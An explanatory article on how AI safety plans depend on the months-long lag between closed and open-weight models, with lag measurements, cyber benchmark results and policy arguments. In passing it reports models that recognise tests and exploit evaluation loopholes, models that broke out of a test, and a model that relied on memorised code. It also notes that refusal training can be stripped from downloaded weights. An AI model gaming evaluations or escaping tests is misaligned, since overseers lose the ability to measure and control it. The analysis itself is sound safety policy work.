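# AI safety strategy if open-weight models match closed ones with little or no delay

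## Why the lag between closed and open models counts as warning time

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, and users can reach it only through the developer's service. The most capable models have usually been closed, and open-weight models have matched them some months later. Many AI safety plans rely on this delay. A dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, where the developer can watch for misuse and cut off users, and everyone else has some time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. It is unclear how much of these plans would still work if the delay shrank to weeks or disappeared.

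### Open and closed release

A large AI model is, in practice, a very big file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributing experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the finished file avoids that cost.

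For the argument about warning time, a model counts as closed unless people can download its weights. The developer of a closed model may keep it entirely private, offer it through a chat application, or let other people's software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Developers of open-weight models let people download the weights, sometimes with the training code and data. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but that term properly requires more. Meta's Llama models come with weights, a restrictive license and no training code, so by the usual standard they are only open-weight.

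Open release has benefits, which organizations that worry about it also list. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists benefits including private hosting that sends no data back to a provider, adaptation to special tasks, and a base that no company can alter or retire while people are using it. Some safety research also requires access to the weights.

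### Why nobody can undo an open release

The developer of a closed model protects it with several safeguards at once. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters what goes in and what comes out, monitors use, and bans accounts. Most of that machinery sits on the server around the model. A download leaves it behind. What travels with the file is the refusal training, which, AISI notes, users who hold the weights can often reverse easily. (Even a safeguard that an expert can switch off in minutes has some use: AISI credits such measures with preventing accidents and stopping unsophisticated users.)

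Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete a model from their pages, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to casual misuse. But deletion does little to stop someone who kept a copy or knows where to find one. *Public Safety*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, concludes that nobody can feasibly reverse a release of weights. Copies also make safeguards harder to repair. When a closed developer learns of a new way around its safeguards, it can install a fix for every user at once. An open-weight developer can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep using it.

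The developer also can't see what people do with the model after they download it. A model on a private machine sends no logs to anyone, and NTIA points out that modified versions are hard to oversee unless their makers choose to upload them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI governance, finds that current frameworks are not equipped for this kind of risk.

While a capability exists only in closed models, their developers can still detect misuse, ban the user, patch the vulnerability or withdraw the model. The months before open models catch up give developers time to respond, but they do not make the capability safe, and misuse still happens. Attackers get past the safeguards of closed models at a high rate, according to Bengio and colleagues, and thieves could take the weights, although there was no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

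### Thresholds and triggers

Those months are useful only if someone notices that they have begun. AI companies have written rules for this. A dangerous capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as substantial help with a biological attack, above which extra precautions are meant to apply. An evaluation trigger is a rule that a precaution starts when a test shows that a model has reached the threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of 12 companies' policies by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that most of the policies outline such thresholds and compare evaluation results with them.

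For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets two levels of dangerous capability. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes to it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at High until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At Critical, safeguards must already be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, reaching High in biology and chemistry triggers tighter security and safeguards against misuse by outside users, while reaching it in AI self-improvement triggers only tighter security. The commentary also noted that the framework had not yet specified its responses to Critical.

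In August 2026, OpenAI told the news site Axios that it was pausing some work because of the cyber capabilities that Astra, an unreleased model, might have. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. By then, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned frontier run on hold. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

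OpenAI was also revising the rules while it applied them. It announced the revision in August, after its models broke out of a test, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The two levels have stayed in use. In November, OpenAI gave another model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

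### The arithmetic of warning

A trigger of this kind also serves as an early warning about open-weight models, though the frameworks were not mainly written for that purpose. When evaluators find a dangerous capability in a closed model, they learn that anyone may soon be able to download a model that has it. AISI calls the interval before open models catch up a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed systems.

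How long is it? Let L be the lag, the time between a closed model first having a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Let d be the delay between the closed model having the capability and evaluators establishing that it does. The warning time W is what remains:

W = L − d

Let R be the response time, which is how long society needs to put an adequate defense in place once it knows of the danger. The defense is ready when the open-weight model arrives only if

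R ≤ W

As a hypothetical example, suppose the lag L is 4 months, the detection delay d is 1 month, and the time R needed to build a defense is 9 months. A closed model gains a dangerous ability on January 1. Evaluators confirm this on February 1, and work on a defense starts that day. An open-weight model with the same ability comes out on May 1, so the warning time W is 3 months. The defense is ready on November 1, 6 months after the open-weight release.

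If L is zero and everything else stays the same, the open-weight model also comes out on January 1. Evaluators report on February 1, one month after the weights become public, so W is minus 1 month. The defense still arrives on November 1, so exposure grows from 6 months to 10.

In this example the defense was late even with the four-month lag, because it needed a lag of 10 months (R plus d) to be ready on time. For a slow defense like this one, losing the lag lengthens an exposure that would have happened anyway, but it can make a quick defense late when it would otherwise have been on time. A defense with an R of 2 months would be ready on April 1, which is a month before the open-weight model with the four-month lag and 3 months after it with no lag. Anyone who says that the lag is vital, or that it hardly matters, is therefore assuming something about R. Once L is zero, even a quick defense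 can be ready on time only if work on it begins before the evaluators' finding.

Each of the three quantities is slipperier than a letter makes it look.

L differs from one ability to the next. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months for cyber skills in 2026 and warned against applying that figure to other capabilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a lag of about two months at release for the leading open-weight model on a general index. Both estimates count from a closed model's release date, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If they did, the true L is longer than the measured one, but the extra time helps only those who know about the private results. In late November 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind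 two encryption standards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. It had shared the work with outside cryptographers and the US government. The company found no practical threat, but if there had been one, only Anthropic and those it had told would have had the head start.

The delay d depends on how much proof evaluators want. Two weeks passed between OpenAI's "preliminary evidence" about Astra and its firm designation. The first suspicion came earlier, and the ability presumably earlier still. But OpenAI paused work because of the suspicion, without waiting for the finding. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers acted similarly in 2025, releasing models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Acting when a danger cannot be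 ruled out shortens d but produces some false alarms. These are acceptable when the precaution is a filter on one company's server, but harder to justify when it is a national program.

In principle, d could be negative if evaluators predicted the capability before a model had it. Google DeepMind (2024) designed its "early warning evaluations" to run often enough to give notice before a model reaches a threshold. If such a test gave three months' notice, W would be three months even at zero lag. However, the defenders would have to persuade people to spend money based on a forecast.

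Bengio and colleagues describe models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected in testing. W could not then be calculated, because evaluators would never have established that the capability existed.

R covers everything between the finding and a working defense, and one danger may require several defenses with very different values of R. Software fixes can be among the faster ones. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and that Mozilla has begun to release fixes. This is the intended use of warning time, with a closed model helping defenders repair software. Defenses against biological attack include systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiles of vaccines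 and antibiotics, and there is no reason to expect these to be ready as quickly as a software update.

### What a trigger can still do without a lag

A developer can still act on tests of its own closed model even if open-weight models do not lag behind it. If OpenAI rates a model High or Critical, it can add safeguards, restrict who may use the model or hold it back, and it has done all of these. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model may move from research to internal use and from there to the public, and names GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back.

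When open models lag closed ones by several months, a new capability in a closed model is a sign that everyone will probably have it before long and that work to prepare should start now. Without the lag, there is no advance warning, because everyone has the capability as soon as it appears in a closed model.

The precaution itself also achieves less. A vetted customer list keeps most attackers from a capability when there is no other way to get it, but if a comparable model is a free download, the list mainly keeps them from one supplier. A closed model's marginal risk, meaning the risk its release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, therefore falls once an open model matches it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without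 comparable protections. This is sensible, since there is no reason to keep a precaution that no longer prevents anything. But Bengio and colleagues warn that when releases are judged by marginal risk, each one can look acceptable while the series adds up to a large increase in total risk.

One trigger that remains fully effective at zero lag is a test that the open-weight developer runs on its own model before release. The test has to assume that users will try to make the model as harmful as they can. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in 2025, for harm and reported that they did not reach its High thresholds. If they had, the company could have withheld the weights. This protection depends on every developer near the frontier running the test and acting on the result, because a single release of a dangerous model makes its capabilities available to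 everyone.

Proposals for dealing with a shrinking lag differ considerably. One is to preserve the lag, for instance by hindering distillation, the cheap training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. Another is to welcome open release even at the frontier, on the view that wide access helps defenders and keeps power from concentrating. Governments and companies could build defenses in advance, so that R has already elapsed when the weights appear. Developers or states could withhold the weights of only the most capable models. Regulators could intervene before release by controlling the computation used for training. Or planners could accept that some open-weight model will pass a dangerous threshold without the knowledge of anyone able to respond, and prepare for harm that evaluators haven't warned about.

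## How long the lag is now and what could end it

Each of these proposals depends on how long the lag is, and researchers measure that by comparing scores. They take an open-weight model's score on some test and look for the first date on which a closed model did at least as well. Let t_c(s) be the date on which a closed model first reached a score s, and t_o(s) the date on which an open-weight model first did. The lag at that score is

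L(s) = t_o(s) − t_c(s)

Raschka calculated the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on November 4, 2026. The model scores 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which rates models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi K3.1 Pro's release. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and closed models had been at its level for 93 days.

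The 64 days is the lag at one score. The 93 days is how far behind the best downloadable model was on December 3, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Only the first kind of figure belongs in the warning-time formula, and 64 days is a minimum because the model published on November 4 was also the first downloadable one to reach the scores between the previous open-weight record and 337. Closed models had reached the lower of those scores earlier, so the lag at those scores was longer.

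### General ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead measures the lag for each day and averages the results. It compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index. In October 2025, Epoch had found an average gap of three months, or about 7 points, for the period since January 2023.

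"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch refits the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts the open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the estimated lag was six months instead of four. That difference is twice the change between the 2025 and 2026 measurements, so the increase from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend.

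Raschka's release-day figures don't show a steady trend either. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1, 2026. So the lag at the end of 2026 is short because of Chinese developers, and without their releases it would be close to six months.

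Mozilla's estimate of the lag for Chinese open-weight models is similar. Tom's Hardware reported it as four months in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and later as three to six months.

The lag differs by skill, and a general index averages over those differences. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's measurements, includes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. A planner who applied the general figure of four months to visual reasoning would have underestimated the lag by about three.

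### Cyber skills

Cybersecurity is the skill with the most measurements, and it is also one of the dangerous ones. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, some suited to a technically minded beginner and others requiring ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in simulated company networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, the model starts with initial access to a network of about 20 machines and must complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

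Those two results are the ends of AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag in cyber skills has shrunk. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also warns that the range may not hold for the next step, because GLM-5.2 caught up with closed models from before April 2026. That month, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen.

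In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. Barry used a cyber version of Epoch's index, which is a different set of benchmarks from AISI's, so this result doesn't mean that the lag grew again after AISI's test.

Even "cyber" is too broad a category. An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do damage. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on both skills in August 2026. CyberGym measures whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives these scores:

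| Model | Access | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | not given | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | closed, vetted users only | 83.8% | 78.0% |

If Z.ai's numbers are right, GLM-5.3 no longer lagged at finding flaws but was still far behind at exploiting them. Z.ai also ran a timed test of attack development, in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

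A large gap in points can still correspond to a lag of only a few months. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reproduces a social media post that lists ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. If those scores are comparable with Z.ai's, GLM-5.3 passed GPT-5.5 and nearly matched Mythos Preview within about four months. It looks so far behind Mythos 5 because the closed models improved a lot in the meantime.

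Government testers have examined the two other open-weight models in the table. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Z.ai reported the same figures for both models, which makes its self-reported 54.4% slightly more credible, unless it copied those figures from the institutes.

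ExploitBench scores include credit for intermediate steps, such as making the program crash. The last step, and the one that matters most to an attacker, is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on 20 on average. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. But Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it and gives it initial access.

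By November the gap in such simulations looked smaller. According to Mediafax, citing WIRED, the testing company Vals compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model for approved users, on two simulated corporate networks it had built. The OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and the DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker has to go through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21.

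### What biases the figures

Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. This is probably because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. If so, a lag that Epoch calculates from public scores is shorter than the real one.

Memorization can also make the measured lag too short. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and had GLM-5.3 look for them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original file can spot changes to it, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. But in some of those runs, the memorized code only supported a finding the model had already made, and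 Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too. Memorization makes the lag look too short only if open-weight models rely on it more than closed ones do, and Irregular's result doesn't establish whether they do.

Testing models on newly created software helps show whether they can find flaws they haven't memorized. The Israeli company A Security generated new web applications, each with 14 planted flaws, and ran two open-weight models and five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI on them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. No closed model did better. This is good evidence that the open models can find flaws they haven't memorized. It is weaker evidence that they have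 caught up with the frontier, because the test included no Anthropic models.

The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, since every benchmark is a product of its era. An old test can become so easy that every new model scores close to the maximum, which makes the lag seem to vanish. This may be happening to CyberGym, where three models from three companies score within one point of each other.

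Other errors make the measured lag too long. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models it tested, and it thinks its figures slightly understate what they can do. People who download a model can make that effort and train it further, so an attacker may end up with a more capable model than the one tested on release day. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by fine-tuning alone, and the score on ExploitBench more than doubled in about two months. Anyone with the GLM-5.2 weights, enough computing power and enough skill could in principle have tried the same.

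Low prices may also make an unreliable open-weight model useful to attackers earlier than the measured lag suggests, because comparisons of average scores don't account for repeated attempts. A full run in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts, as Kimi K3 did, would have about a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts. However, a rate based on ten attempts is rough, and the simulation has no defenders who would notice the failed attempts.

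The error that is hardest to size concerns closed models that nobody outside can test. Epoch's figures have this problem as well as Raschka's, because Epoch can include only models with enough public benchmark results. Suppose a closed developer has a model for a time h before releasing it. The lag between public releases is then

P = L − h

where L is the real lag. If P is four months and closed developers typically hold models for two, L is six months. Researchers can measure P, but the warning time depends on L.

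### Distillation and cheaper algorithms

A developer that distills a stronger model shortens the real lag because it skips some of the work of discovering how to produce the ability. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from November 2026, reports that many people believe Chinese laboratories made their recent leaps this way, though several of the laboratories deny it. Closed developers have started to resist distillation. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that is especially useful for training a copy. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with this.

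Tom's Hardware estimates that the lag could grow from the present three to six months to nine months if defenses against distillation hold. This is a journalist's estimate, and it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because the article also lists the chip shortage as a cause. If distillation accounted for the whole increase, it would be saving open-weight developers three to six months.

Distillation may also copy a model's abilities unevenly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because a student model learns from the outputs its developer collects, and closed developers try to block outputs that help with attacks. GLM-5.3's score a few weeks later suggests that open-weight developers can fill such a gap by other means. Z.ai attributes the model's gains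 to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks in simulated workspaces and is rewarded for success.

Distillation alone can't bring the lag to zero. Outsiders can't copy a stronger model until its developer lets them query it, and they then need time to collect outputs, train their own model and publish it. To catch up fully, an open-weight developer needs its own source of progress.

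More efficient algorithms could end the lag. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, and Epoch estimates that its training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-5 scores 150 after an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Epoch marks that estimate as speculative. The scores' margins of error overlap, so Moonshot reached about the same level less than six months after GPT-5 with roughly an eleventh of the computation. These estimates can't show how much of the reduction came from better algorithms, how much from better data and how much from distillation.

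Such savings shorten the real lag only if open-weight developers gain more from them than closed ones do. A closed developer can usually adopt the same method and run it on more chips, which moves the frontier forward again. The lag could still shrink if extra computation stops adding much ability, or if an open-weight developer finds a method that the others lack. Whether or not the lag shrinks, each fall in training cost increases the number of developers who can cross a fixed danger threshold.

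### Published and stolen weights

A leading developer could end the lag fastest by publishing the weights of its best model. The lag between public releases would then be zero, but if the developer had kept the finished model private for two months first, the real lag would be two months.

The leading closed developers show no sign of publishing their newest models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* observes that they don't publish even their older ones, partly because they fear distillation. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the larger version scored 141 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, a closed model released two days later, scored 150. At least one Chinese open-weight model was already ahead of gpt-oss, so the release didn't shorten the general lag. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting the leading laboratories cooperate against distillation and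 theft without breaking antitrust law. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The parties would then be choosing how far American open-weight models lag behind American closed ones.

An open-weight developer could also overtake the closed ones. Z.ai says this has already happened in one skill, by 0.7 percentage points on CyberGym. In that case there is no earlier closed model to show what is coming, so the only notice is the time between the developer's announcement of the model and its release. Z.ai planned to leave about two weeks for testing with selected security partners. Moonshot had planned at most 11 days for Kimi K3.

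Theft would have the same effect as publication if the thief or someone else put the file online. No such case had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025. If the developer hadn't yet released the stolen model, the open-weight version would appear before the public closed one, and the lag between public releases would be negative. If the thief kept the file private, the lag would stay the same and planners who watch public releases would see no sign of the theft, but one attacker would have the frontier model without its safeguards.

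### Pauses and withheld models

Closed developers can shorten the real lag by pausing training, because they then gain new abilities later while open-weight developers keep working. If a closed developer instead finishes a model and withholds it, only the lag between public releases shrinks. The real lag stays the same because the developer already has the ability.

In 2026, OpenAI paused training more than once in the summer and later decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The two-week pause shortened the real lag by at most about two weeks, and perhaps not at all. The lag is measured from the first closed model with a given ability, whichever company built it, so a pause at one company affects the lag only for abilities in which that company was ahead. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on Raschka's index.

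A longer pause by all the closed developers could end the lag. If the lag is four months and open-weight developers keep up their pace, they would catch up four months into the pause. They might slow down as they got closer, because those that depend on distillation would run out of new models to copy. But a pause meant to gain time for safety work could also use up the warning time that the lag provides.

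Withheld models mainly distort measurements of the lag. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model in January and never releases it, and an open-weight model with the same abilities appears in May. The public record would show an open-weight model taking the lead, although the real lag was about four months. As closed developers withhold more models, public figures will increasingly understate the lag.

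### Why the lag may last

The difference in computing power is the main reason to expect the lag to continue. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative estimates for closed models are about 50 times as high for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and about 7 times as high for GPT-5. Chinese developers also have trouble getting better chips. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second and Nvidia's Rubin at 50 quadrillion when running models. It also reports that the US tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases as a result.

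Closed developers may also speed up by using their own models for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the share of its two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents could complete rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. A laboratory with the best research agent, particularly one it hasn't released, could advance faster than laboratories that have to use older ones. But OpenAI stresses that people remain central to the work, and the agents completed only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for running models. Research agents could therefore widen the lag, but no measurement yet shows that they have.

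Some of the evidence that the gap is widening is weaker than it looks. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5. In November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. But Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, and Chinese models do worse on some of the tests it added. On the common scale Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the closed models by less than Kimi K3 had. The nine-month figure in the Tom's Hardware article is a forecast, and measurements up to December 3 don't yet support it.

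The chip shortage also holds back only some of the developers who might publish weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about four times the estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro two years later, and the model was 71 days behind closed ones at release. American companies can still buy the chips to train a similar model, and export controls would not stop them from publishing its weights.

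## The case that the lag is essential

People who think safety depends on the lag say it gives leading developers time to prepare for new dangers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the developers who spend the most on computation will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and that falling costs will then spread those capabilities to everyone else. While few people have a dangerous capability, the leaders can test for it, warn others and help build defenses. They lose that time if open-weight models with the same capability arrive at the same time.

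### Why the biggest spenders come first

In this account, a developer's money turns into a model's performance in two steps. Hardware prices determine how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how well a model performs after a given number of operations. If i is the amount spent on computation and p is performance, then

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h converts dollars into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5.

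Pilz and colleagues separate two results of this progress. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model. Suppose a model needs a certain level of performance to write working attack software. The biggest spender reaches that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually a hobbyist, but by then the biggest spender has a much better model.

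A simplified version of this account gives a length for the lag. If the cost of a given performance halves every h months, a developer with 1/k of the leader's budget reaches it L months later, where

L = h × log₂ k

In image recognition, the computation needed for a fixed accuracy halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computation would be 30 months behind. Yet Kimi K2.5 roughly matched GPT-5 in less than six months with about an eleventh of the computation. Either the computation language models need is falling much faster than it did for image classifiers, or open-weight developers have help that this calculation leaves out, such as distillation.

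The lag also gives defenders better tools than attackers for as long as it lasts. A defender with access to the best closed model can look for software flaws that an attacker's open-weight model can't yet exploit. Without the lag, the only advantage left would be that large developers can run many more copies of a model than most attackers can.

Pilz and colleagues name several limits to the argument. When a model is already about as good at a task as anyone needs, cheaper training helps only the followers, and the leaders lose their head start. In some fields, a better model may not protect anyone. For example, a very capable protein predictor may fail to find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. Some dangerous capabilities may not need much computing power to develop. The protein-structure model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what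 OpenAI's GPT-3 took. A small laboratory could publish a dangerous biological tool of that size before any leading closed model had shown the same danger.

### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. It is the limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare. AISI's "preparation time" is narrower because it covers only defenders who can use the best closed systems. A hospital without that access can still use Toner's buffer to plan how it would recover from an attack.

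Toner values the interval but rejects the strategy of keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, lock down weights and build safeguards into models. She objects that the capability a terrorist needs is fixed. A government can monitor the frontier by watching the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but to stop a novice from making smallpox, it has to control every model above a certain level, and the cost of training one keeps falling. She estimates that something that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

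She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. As the amount falls, the controls become more invasive and less effective. At first inspectors watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, as they do now by keeping frontier models private. Researchers can also get better at forecasting specific dangers, so that preparation starts sooner. In the formula W = L − d, delay raises L and forecasting lowers d. She supports both, so her disagreement with many advocates of nonproliferation is smaller than her title suggests. When she presses them, some turn out to want a delay of a year or two.

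She doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Z.ai came close to the second case when it fine-tuned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

### Closed models as advance indicators

The lag makes forecasting fairly simple. Evaluators test a closed model for a dangerous skill, note the date, and add the usual lag for that skill:

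expected open-weight arrival = date of the closed model + lag for that skill

In cybersecurity, AISI found that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on short tasks and almost seven on long attacks through a network. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks this difference fits a wider pattern in which open-weight models look strong on the surface but sometimes generalize less well. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.) A planner who worries about complete attacks should therefore use the longer figure as the best estimate of the lag and the shorter one to set the deadline.

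Governments can also use a closed model as a benchmark for deciding when a policy should cover open-weight models. In August 2026, the Transformer article *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* noted reports that the White House planned to extend its AI framework to open-weight models once those models matched the cyber ability of Anthropic's Mythos.

Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026, is a good test of the method. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) called its ability to write exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. It could find flaws, turn them into the building blocks of an attack, and combine those into a complete attack. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months would put the arrival of an open-weight model with similar ability between August and November 2026.

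Other forecasts were slower. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. BestHub's *Claude Mythos Preview Crushes Benchmarks and Reveals 27‑Year‑Old Zero‑Day*, a summary of the launch that doesn't name the analysts it cites, gave 6 to 18 months for other laboratories. Counted from April, the forecasts are:

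| Basis of the forecast | What would arrive | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's lag for 2026 | an open-weight match | August to November 2026 |
| AISI's lag for most of 2025 | an open-weight match | October 2026 to February 2027 |
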